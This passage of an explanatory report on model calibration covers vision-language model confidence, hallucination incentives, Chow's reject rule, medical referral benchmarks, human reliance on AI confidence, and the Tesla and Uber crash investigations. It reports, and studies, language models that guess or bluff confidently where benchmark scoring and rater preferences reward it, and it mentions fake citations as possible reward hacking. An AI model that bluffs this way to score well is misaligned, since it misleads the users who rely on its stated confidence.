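Stated confidence is often much worse calibrated than these multiple-choice probabilities. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models to answer questions and say how confident they were. Most of the models had an ECE above 0.25 in most settings. The table shows five of the ten models on the benchmarks MMMU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and MathVision, which contains mathematics problems with diagrams.

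| Model | MMMU-Pro: accuracy / ECE | MathVision: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% / 0.047 | 56.0% / 0.111 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% / 0.174 | 52.4% / 0.327 |
| o1 | 70.4% / 0.245 | 51.0% / 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% / 0.321 | 43.0% / 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8% / 0.392 | 40.8% / 0.580 |

The study's calibration curves suggest that GPT-4.1 was overconfident throughout. If so, its stated confidence on MathVision averaged about 97% while only 43% of its answers were correct, and a user would learn almost nothing from that confidence.

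The two best models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, are what the researchers call visual reasoning models, which work with the image during their reasoning instead of reasoning only in text. On MMMU-Pro, o1 was nearly as accurate as o3 but had five times the ECE, so greater accuracy doesn't explain o3's advantage. But the category contains only two models, both from one company, and they differ greatly from each other, so something else in o3's training could be responsible. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the figures may not describe their successors.

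Calibration also depends on the form of the question. When Xuan and colleagues gave o1 mathematical functions, its ECE was 0.187 for pictures of the functions and 0.007 for the same functions as formulas. Formulas were much easier for the models, and a model that is almost always right can give confidences near 100% without being overconfident.

Confidence computed from token probabilities can also be poorly calibrated. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 open questions about photographs. The model's confidence, measured as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, was about 0.999 on nearly every answer, but its accuracy was 55.6%. Temperature scaling could lower the average confidence to match the accuracy, but the scores vary too little to show which answers to check. Erol graded answers by matching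 text, which is only approximate, but grading errors can't plausibly explain a gap of 44 percentage points.

### Does the way we score models reward guessing?

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining makes some hallucinations unavoidable and that common benchmarks discourage developers from removing them.

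The first part of the argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Suppose someone uses the model's probabilities to sort an equal mix of true statements and random plausible errors into true and false. When there are far more possible errors than truths, the share of false statements the model writes is at least about twice its error rate at this sorting task. People's birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn from the text, so it can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) argued for an earlier version of this result.

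Calibration doesn't prevent these errors. A model with no information about someone's birthday can assign each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which is perfectly calibrated. But when it has to generate an answer, it outputs one date with no sign of uncertainty, and that date is wrong 364 times out of 365.

The second part of the argument is that a model may guess instead of saying "I don't know" because of how benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with a chance $p > 0$ of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and several other widely cited benchmarks that score this way.

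In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a co-author of the paper proposed giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a negative score for a wrong answer, set according to the confidence that the situation demands. For a confidence threshold $t$, the penalty that works is $t/(1-t)$, because

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad p > t.$$

Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Under the usual scoring, it gets 600 points if it abstains when unsure and about 640 if it always guesses. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the model still gets 600 if it abstains when unsure but about −440 if it always guesses.

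OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors. If a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one and an abstention scored zero, the totals per 100 questions would be −51 for o4-mini and −4 for the GPT-5 model, so both would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

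The arithmetic of the scoring argument is hard to dispute. The claim that benchmark scoring is why hallucinations persist in practice is less certain, because it depends on how much developers train and select models to do well on those benchmarks. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentive as causes but don't separate them empirically. It proposes to separate them by comparing questions about obscure things that exist with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but an honest reply would differ between them.

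Human feedback is another possible cause. People who rate answers tend to prefer confident ones and ones that agree with them, so training on their ratings could reward bluffing even if every benchmark changed its scoring. *The System Hallucination Scale* also describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. The two results are compatible because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer as an error, while Kalai and colleagues count only false statements. The second definition is more useful for a user who can accept an occasional "I don't know".

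### What a Bayesian adapter leaves out

Bayesian adapters address uncertainty about the fine-tuned weights, which is a different problem from guessing. The pretrained weights $W_0$ are the same in every sample, so if they encode a factual error that fine-tuning didn't correct, all ten sampled models are likely to share it. LoRA also starts with $B$ at zero, so before fine-tuning, every sample from BLoB or ScalaBL is identical to the pretrained model. The estimated uncertainty about the weights is therefore zero, even though no data has been used yet.

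In the birthday example, even a perfect posterior over all the weights might change little. If every plausible model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, their average does too. The probabilities are already right, and the error comes from stating a single date without qualification. There is also no reason to expect averaging to make the confidence a model states in words more accurate, since it only averages the probabilities of writing "90%" or "50%".

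Better-calibrated probabilities are still useful in a system that abstains when confidence falls below a threshold. If fine-tuning on a few hundred examples has made the model overconfident, a Bayesian adapter can improve its calibration, and so can temperature scaling if labelled examples are available. With either method, the developer has to build the threshold into the system or train the model to abstain below it.

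## What does overconfidence cost when errors are expensive?

A wrong probability does harm only when it changes what someone does. Suppose a screening programme either sends patients home or refers them to a specialist, and missing a disease is fifty times as bad as referring a healthy person. The programme should refer patients who have a 4% chance of disease, but if its network gives them a probability of 0.5%, it will wrongly send them home.

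### From a probability to a decision

Let a missed disease cost 50 and a needless referral cost 1, and let $p$ be the probability of disease. Sending the patient home costs $50p$ on average, and referring the patient costs $1-p$. Referral is therefore the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+50} = \frac{1}{51} \approx 2\%.$$

With other costs, the threshold is the cost of a needless referral divided by the sum of the two costs. Choosing those costs is a medical and ethical judgement that calibration cannot replace.

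For patients with a true rate of 4%, the average cost is 2 per patient if the programme sends them home and 0.96 if it refers them. If a network estimates their rate at 0.5%, the programme sends them home. Among 10,000 such patients, this leads to 400 missed cases instead of the 50 the network predicts, and a total cost of 20,000 instead of the 9,600 that referral would cost.

The gap between 0.5% and 4% is only 3.5 percentage points, which would hardly show in the ECE. A network that gave the same patients 10% would be six points off but would do no extra harm, because 4% and 10% are both above the threshold. An error matters only if it moves a case across the threshold, which lies close to 0 or 1 when mistakes are expensive.

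### Chow's rule for handing a case to a person

Many systems have a further option, which is to leave the case to a person. C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when a classifier should do this. Let a wrong answer cost $E$ and a review cost $R$. Acting on an answer with confidence $p$ costs $(1-p)E$ on average, so the system should act only if that is less than $R$, which means

$$p > 1 - \frac{R}{E}.$$

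If a review costs 2 and an error costs 100, the threshold is 0.98.

In the earlier example of 1,000 predictions, the network made 800 with a confidence of 0.99, and 94% of those were right. Chow's rule accepts all 800 at an expected cost of 800. The 48 actual errors cost 4,800, while reviewing all 800 predictions would have cost 1,600. If the network's confidence were corrected, the rule would send all 1,000 predictions to a person. The overconfidence hid the fact that the network isn't accurate enough to work alone at these costs.

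The rule only needs each estimated probability to be on the correct side of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96 (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). But *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the rule is optimal only for someone who knows the true probabilities, which nobody does in practice.

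The simple version also treats all errors as equally bad. If a missed disease costs 100, a needless treatment 10 and a review 2, the system should send patients home when their probability of disease is below 2%, treat them when it is above 80%, and refer everyone in between to a person. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a separate review cost for each input, so a hospital could require more confidence to skip review by day than at night, when specialists are scarce.

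Reviewers also make mistakes. If they are wrong in a share $e$ of cases, a review costs $R + eE$ on average, and the threshold falls to $1 - R/E - e$. In the example, reviewing the 800 predictions is worthwhile only if the reviewers are wrong less than 4% of the time.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes rejecting ambiguous cases from rejecting novel ones. Chow's rule suits ambiguous cases. If a classifier that labels images "benign" or "malignant" is given a photograph of a shoe, neither label has a true probability, so the system needs a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

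### Calibration and ranking

When a system leaves some cases to people, coverage is the share of cases it handles itself, and selective risk is its error rate on that share. Both depend on how well the system's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare real classifiers with one that ranks all its correct predictions above its wrong ones. With 88% accuracy, such a classifier could answer 88% of cases without error. If it answered 95% of cases, it would be right on 0.88/0.95, or 92.6%, of them. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the shortfall of real classifiers to randomness in the labels, the limits of the model, poor ranking, chance in a finite test set, and a remainder that includes distribution shift.

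Temperature scaling barely improves a poor ranking of inputs by confidence. With two classes it preserves the order, as explained earlier, and with more classes it changes the order only occasionally. Suppose one input has a single serious rival class, with a logit 2 below the top one, and another input has ten rivals, each 5 below. Their confidences are 0.88 and 0.94. At a temperature of 2 they become 0.73 and 0.55, so the order reverses. Rabanser and Papernot found that such changes are rare and have little effect. Temperature scaling therefore helps a deployer apply Chow's threshold, but not choose which cases to review first.

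In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that moderate online content, six models each left half of the items to people. Choosing those items by confidence instead of at random lowered the error rate on the rest by 7.4 to 13.5 percentage points. The gain depended on how well confidence ranked errors below correct answers, not on accuracy or ECE. Token probabilities gave the best ranking for all six models, ahead of confidence stated in words.

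Bayesian averaging can change both the level of confidence and the ranking of cases by confidence, because it lowers confidence most where the sampled networks' predictions differ. The new ranking is better only if the predictions differ more on the cases the networks get wrong, which has to be tested on real data.

### The diabetic retinopathy benchmark

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough test of this kind. It extends *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019), which proposed referral of eye scans as a more realistic test than the small data sets then in use. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. The networks had to decide whether a scan showed at least moderate disease, the point at which guidelines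 call for a specialist.

Band and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 35,126 American scans. They tested them on another 42,670 American scans, 19% of which showed disease at that level, and on 2,929 scans from India taken with different equipment. For each method, they tried at least 32 training settings and repeated the best one six times. They then simulated referring the scans with the most uncertain predictions to a doctor, and measured accuracy on the rest.

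| Method | American scans: no referral / 50% / 70% referred | Indian scans: no referral / 50% / 70% referred |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic network | 88.6% / 95.9% / 96.5% | 86.2% / 87.6% / 85.4% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 85.7% / 94.5% / 95.9% | 84.1% / 92.1% / 92.7% |
| Function-space variational inference | 89.8% / 96.4% / 97.2% | 87.6% / 90.7% / 89.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% / 97.4% / 98.1% | 86.8% / 88.1% / 88.2% |
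| Ensemble of 3 | 90.3% / 97.2% / 97.9% | 87.5% / 92.4% / 90.1% |
| Ensemble of 3 mean-field networks | 87.8% / 95.4% / 96.7% | 87.0% / 93.7% / 94.0% |
| Ensemble of 3 dropout networks | 91.6% / 97.8% / 98.4% | 87.6% / 88.0% / 87.7% |

Function-space variational inference places the prior on the network's outputs instead of its weights. A radial variational network in the same benchmark was 74% accurate on the American scans, which is less accurate than labeling every scan healthy.

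On familiar scans, referral worked for every method in the table. With half of the scans referred, the deterministic network made about 875 errors on the 21,335 it kept, the ensemble about 600 and dropout about 555. The table has no temperature-scaled baseline, but temperature scaling wouldn't change the deterministic network's result, because it can't change how a two-class model ranks scans by uncertainty. Some of dropout's lead may come from its effect on training, since the deterministic network used only weight decay for regularization.

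The deterministic network misclassified 13.8% of all the Indian scans and 14.6% of the scans in the 30% it was most certain about, so referring its least certain scans worked no better than referring scans at random. Dropout, the best single network on American scans, gained almost nothing from referral on the Indian ones, while mean-field inference, one of the weakest on American scans, gained eight points. A hospital that chose a method for Indian patients from the American results would therefore have chosen poorly.

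The networks failed because they did not become less certain about the Indian scans. Band and colleagues tested whether uncertainty could distinguish these scans from American ones. The AUROC was 0.38 for the deterministic network and for dropout, and 0.42 for the ensemble. Chance is 0.5, so these networks tended to be more certain about the Indian scans than the American ones. Mean-field inference scored 0.51, about the same as chance.

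The usual measure of a diagnostic test did not reveal a problem. The deterministic network gave a diseased scan a higher disease probability than a healthy one 92% of the time on Indian scans, up from 87% on American scans. Nearly all methods met the British health service's standard of 85% sensitivity (the share of diseased cases detected) and 80% specificity (the share of healthy cases cleared) on the Indian scans, though only the dropout versions had met it on the American ones.

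The calibration measures give yet another ranking:

| Method | ECE, American / Indian | NLL, American / Indian |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic network | 0.10 / 0.13 | 1.27 / 2.68 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.11 / 0.13 | 0.91 / 1.26 |
| Function-space variational inference | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.35 / 0.72 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.03 / 0.09 | 0.29 / 1.07 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.60 / 1.60 |
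| Ensemble of 3 mean-field networks | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.53 / 0.72 |
| Ensemble of 3 dropout networks | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.25 / 0.92 |

On Indian scans, mean-field inference had the same ECE as the deterministic network but far more useful referrals. The lack of a temperature-scaled baseline matters here because the deterministic network's NLL on familiar scans was 1.27, much worse than the 0.69 from answering 50/50 every time. A single temperature would have lowered it to 0.69 or less.

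In a second task, Band and colleagues trained networks only on scans with at most moderate disease, then tested them on 3,524 scans with severe disease, so every error was a missed severe case.

| Method | Accuracy on severe cases: no referral / 50% / 70% referred | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic network | 74.4% / 93.2% / 98.6% | 0.23 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 71.5% / 86.7% / 94.1% | 0.19 |
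| Function-space variational inference | 68.6% / 88.5% / 99.6% | 0.23 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.4% / 99.5% / 100% | 0.06 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 74.5% / 89.8% / 97.0% | 0.15 |

With half of the scans referred, dropout missed about 9 severe cases, the deterministic network 120 and the ensemble 180. The ensemble had a lower ECE than the deterministic network but was no better at choosing which scans to refer. The difference in missed cases between these two is within the variation between training runs, but dropout's lead over both is larger than that variation.

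Band and colleagues also repeated the Indian test after using a few hundred Indian scans to choose the training settings. Accuracy and referral clearly improved, although the networks never trained on those scans. A small labelled sample from the new site may help a deployer more than a different Bayesian method.

### Recent clinical studies of abstention

Few studies have applied abstention to medical images, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, and it is still unclear whether a single network's confidence can match an ensemble's there. Recent results show gains in accuracy, but these need careful interpretation.

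*Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* reports accuracy of 89.7% on all cases, 93.2% after deferring the most uncertain 10%, and 95.1% after deferring 20%. Out of 1,000 patients, deferring 200 would remove 64 of 103 errors from the automatic answers. The share of missed cancers among the remaining cases also fell, but some confident errors remained. If a review costs 2 and an error costs 100, a doctor should still review the other 800, since their accuracy as a group is below the 98% threshold given by Chow's rule.

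Accuracy can also rise while a network still misses many abnormal cases. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a network classified images of the digestive tract at a resolution it had not trained on. Keeping only the most certain quarter of predictions raised accuracy from 68% to 85%. Specificity rose to 98.5%, but sensitivity rose only from 46% to 61%, so the network still missed 39% of the abnormal cases in that quarter. It was useful for clearing normal images, but experts still had to do most of the disease detection. When training and test images had the same resolution, the most certain quarter contained no errors.

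A network may also defer mostly one kind of case. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* tested tumour-outlining networks on scans from another source. After one network deferred 30% of its cases, the average overlap with the correct outlines rose from 0.37 to 0.52, where 1 is perfect. But the network had found no tumour in 22 of the 35 deferred cases, and a simple check would catch those without a confidence score. Two thirds of the deferred tumours were smaller than 5 millilitres, so the 0.52 figure applies mainly to large tumours.

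### How many error-free tests are enough?

A deployer who wants to accept answers without review has to show that the accepted answers are almost always right. If the true error rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-q)^n$. To rule out an error rate of $q$ or more with 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 0.05:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}.$$

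For an error rate below 1 in 10,000, that means about 30,000 cases without an error. One error raises the requirement to about 47,000. Since Chow's rule allows an error rate of $R/E$, the number of error-free cases needed is about $3E/R$. If a review costs $R = 2$ and an error costs $E = 100$, about 150 are enough. If an error costs 10,000 times as much as a review, the deployer needs 30,000.

The practical requirement is often much larger:

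- Only accepted cases count. A system that accepts a quarter of its cases has to process 120,000 to collect 30,000.
- If the error is a missed disease that affects 1% of patients, 30,000 diseased patients means screening about 3 million people.
- Scans of both eyes of one patient are not independent, so they count for less than two cases.
- A good system can fail. One with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without an error.

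A test also applies only to the network and the population tested, so its results may not hold after retraining the network or replacing the scanner. A confidence of 0.9999 can't replace the test, because checking whether that confidence is justified takes just as many cases. Conformal prediction doesn't remove the need for many cases either. For a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the basic method needs at least 9,999 held-out examples before it can exclude any class.

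### How people use displayed confidence

Often a person makes the decision after seeing the network's answer and its confidence. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, by Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, found that people made better decisions when they saw calibrated uncertainty for each case alongside the predictions than when they saw the predictions alone.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 Americans to judge from a short profile whether someone earned more than $80,000. Four groups had help from a model that was right on 32 of the 40 profiles. The researchers chose the eight errors so that the model's confidence was suitably low on four and misleadingly high on the other four.

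| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the model is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the model's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Always following the model would have scored 80%. Only two groups did better than that: people who saw the model's confidence in each case and people who saw its accuracy on similar people. They were also the only groups that did significantly better than people without help. But when the model was wrong and overconfident, their odds of following it were 2.8 and 1.9 times as high, respectively, as those of people who saw only predictions. When the model was wrong and its confidence was suitably low, their odds were 39% and 45% lower.

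*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), a later article for clinicians by the same group, describes the AI's accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original data don't support this claim well. Showing people this accuracy still made them more likely to follow confident errors than showing them predictions alone, and its advantage over showing ordinary confidence was not statistically significant. The participants were not doctors, so the result may not apply in clinics.

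In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) varied the confidence an AI displayed while keeping its accuracy at 70%. The 126 participants guessed which city a photograph showed, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. The AI's average displayed confidence was 60% (underconfident), 70% (calibrated) or 80% (overconfident). Calibrated advice improved participants' accuracy by 11.9 points, and overconfident advice improved it by 7.2. Participants followed wrong advice more often when it was overconfident, and only 26% of those in the overconfident group noticed the overconfidence.

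Telling people that an AI was miscalibrated didn't improve their overall results. In a second experiment with another 126 participants, the researchers disclosed whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave feedback during practice. About three quarters now recognised the miscalibration. They followed fewer wrong answers from the overconfident AI, but they also trusted its predictions less and rejected more correct ones, which cancelled the benefit. Correcting the AI's confidence before users see it looks like the better remedy.

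*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, reports a larger effect among 184 people who solved logic puzzles with a simulated AI. Accuracy rose by 20 points on puzzles with "calibrated" advice and by 2 points with "miscalibrated" advice. But the study called advice calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. That describes good ranking more than calibration, so the experiment mostly shows how much people gain when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

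UC Irvine (2025) reports that people trusted a language model's answers more when its explanations expressed more certainty. They also trusted longer explanations more, even when the answers were no more accurate.

Chow's rule assumes that a reviewer catches errors, but a reviewer who has seen the AI's answer may not judge independently. In Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings*, people's decisions deteriorated most when the algorithm was most wrong, even when the accompanying data contradicted it. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in a fact-checking experiment that people made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in their data was to automate the confident cases and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. This saves human effort for the cases that need it, but no one checks the confident cases for errors.

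### What underconfidence costs

Lowering the confidence of every prediction to be safe also causes losses. Suppose the screening network predicts a 4% risk for patients whose true rate is 0.5%. The programme refers them, at an expected loss of 0.995 each, when sending them home would have lost only 0.25. Over 10,000 patients, the avoidable loss is 7,450, not much less than the 10,400 in the opposite case. Since most people in a screening programme are healthy, this error can affect more patients, and its total loss can easily be larger.

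A cost of 1 may also understate the harm of needless referrals. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* cites evidence that a false alarm in breast screening can cause anxiety for up to three years and makes women less likely to return for later rounds. A programme that refers too many healthy women may therefore miss cancers in the future.

Staff may stop taking the warnings seriously. Even with perfect calibration, 50 of every 51 referrals right at the 2% threshold are unnecessary, and underconfidence adds more unnecessary referrals. If specialists dismissed a tenth of referrals without examining them properly, they would miss four of the 40 cases among 1,000 patients with a true rate of 4%, for a loss of 200.

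Under Chow's rule, a needless review adds at most 2 to the loss, while accepting a wrong answer can add 98 more than reviewing it would. So underconfidence is safer in a single case if the reviewer is reliable. That advantage can disappear when people only receive advice. In the first experiment by Li and colleagues, participants followed 57% of the calibrated advice but only 40% of the underconfident advice. With the underconfident AI, their accuracy improved by only 6.5 points, slightly less than with the overconfident AI. Fregosi and colleagues cite earlier work in which exaggerated confidence improved people's decisions, perhaps because people give AI advice too little weight. Deliberately exaggerating confidence would be risky where errors are serious, because it also makes confident mistakes harder to reject.

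## What do accidents, hospital use and safety rules show?

Official investigations of a 2016 Tesla crash in Florida found that the car's braking system was not designed to recognise a trailer crossing the road, and they recovered no record of how confident any network had been. Writers on neural network uncertainty often cite the crash as a death caused by overconfidence, saying the car mistook the side of the white trailer for bright sky, but the investigations don't support that account. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the software kept reclassifying what it had detected, and the rest of the system handled that uncertainty badly.

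### The 2016 crash in Florida

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove at 74 mph into the side of a semitrailer that was turning left across a highway near Williston. The crash killed the driver, who was using Autopilot, a system that keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed. The "bright sky" account goes back at least to a Tesla blog post from 30 June. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor-trailer against a brightly lit sky". Later retellings often treat this as the same error as classifying the trailer as sky, but the two are different.

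Two US agencies investigated. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can seek recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the causes of accidents and recommends changes.

NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) explains why the car didn't brake. Automatic emergency braking required the camera and the radar to agree. The camera's software classified targets using a large set of images of the rears of vehicles, so it did not classify the side of a trailer as a target. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. None of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA asked indicated that its cars up to the 2016 model year were designed to brake for crossing traffic. In track tests, neither a Tesla nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to an artificial vehicle crossing its path.

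NHTSA closed the case in January 2017 without identifying a defect, but added that this was not a finding that no defect existed. It judged the system against its design and against what other manufacturers sold, which does not show whether the system's confidence was justified.

The NTSB found little evidence that glare was to blame. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said that glare was not a problem. The car's data contained no sign that it had detected the trailer as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. Investigators recovered some camera images, but these came from an earlier, unrelated event. Poor contrast between the trailer and the sky may still have played a part, but nobody can check how the camera software classified the trailer or what probability it assigned.

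The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* gives the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It names Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the system let the driver stop paying attention for long periods and use it on roads it wasn't meant for. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds during that time.

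Arguably, the driver was overconfident rather than the car. A blue steering wheel on the display showed that automatic steering was on, but not how well the system was interpreting the road ahead. The experiments in the previous section suggest that people who see only a system's output tend to follow it even when it is wrong. However, a confidence display would have helped here only if the car had detected that something was there.

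Calibration, as usually measured, doesn't cover objects that a detector misses. Suppose a detector reports 1,000 vehicles, each with 95% confidence, and 950 of them are real, so its reports are perfectly calibrated. If it also misses 100 vehicles, the calibration of its reports stays the same, because a vehicle it never reports has no confidence score to check. To count such misses, a developer would have to test how often the road is clear when the system treats it as clear.

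### The 2018 Uber death in Arizona

The Uber crash is more informative because investigators had a detailed record of the software's decisions. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* describes how a modified Volvo under computer control struck a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night, away from a crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

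The full report by the NTSB gives a timeline of what the software took her for and where it expected her to go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
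| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The changing labels became a much more serious problem because of how the planning software predicted an object's path. It used the object's past positions and a goal that depended on its class. For example, it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to travel along that lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so it treated them as stationary. The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the software discarded her past positions whenever it changed her class.

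The timeline lists classes, not probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the classifier was overconfident. A calibrated classifier could have produced the same sequence. It might have given vehicle 0.40, bicycle 0.35 and other 0.25, and a moment later vehicle 0.35, bicycle 0.40 and other 0.25. These forecasts are almost equally uncertain, but a planner that keeps only the most likely class would switch from vehicle to bicycle and start again with no history. Averaging over many networks might have made the label change less often, but it would not have fixed a rule that discards the history when the label changes.

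Identifying the object also mattered little to the decision to slow down. All three labels were consistent with something moving across the road, and that decision depended on the chance that it would enter the car's lane. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, the threshold from the previous section is a collision probability of about 0.1%. A planner that treats the most likely path as certain can't apply this threshold, because it ignores all the less likely paths.

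### Why the Uber car did not brake

The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but then did nothing for one second. Uber had built in this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but she got no alert when the delay began.

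After the delay, the car was allowed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

The failure to predict her path probably did more harm than the delay. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so the car took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Within those limits, braking immediately at 1.2 seconds before impact would have lowered the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Full braking from the first instant would have lowered it to below 20 mph. But even within Uber's limits, the car could have stopped completely if it had started braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. By then its sensors had been detecting her for more than three seconds.

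The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the collision, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the computer was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. The emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates somewhat how well the braking would have worked.

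The human backup also failed. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. It also criticised Uber's inadequate safety culture, including its decision to put one operator in the car instead of two.

Uber's later changes mostly concerned how the system used its information. The software now kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and it could brake hard to soften a collision it couldn't avoid. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second operator back in the car. None of these changes requires a better-calibrated classifier, although a planner that weighs several possible paths would benefit from one.

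### Tesla's current software in poor visibility

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's newer driving software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), detects when its cameras can't see properly. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, and FSD relies on cameras alone. A separate function, the degradation detection system, is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and to warn the driver.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed by March 2026, Tesla's FSD system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

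Tesla started work on an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. As of March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

These findings led NHTSA (2026) to open an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek (2026) describes this as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) still referred to an "alleged defect", so the crashes do not yet prove there is one. In August, NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to finish answering one of its questions.

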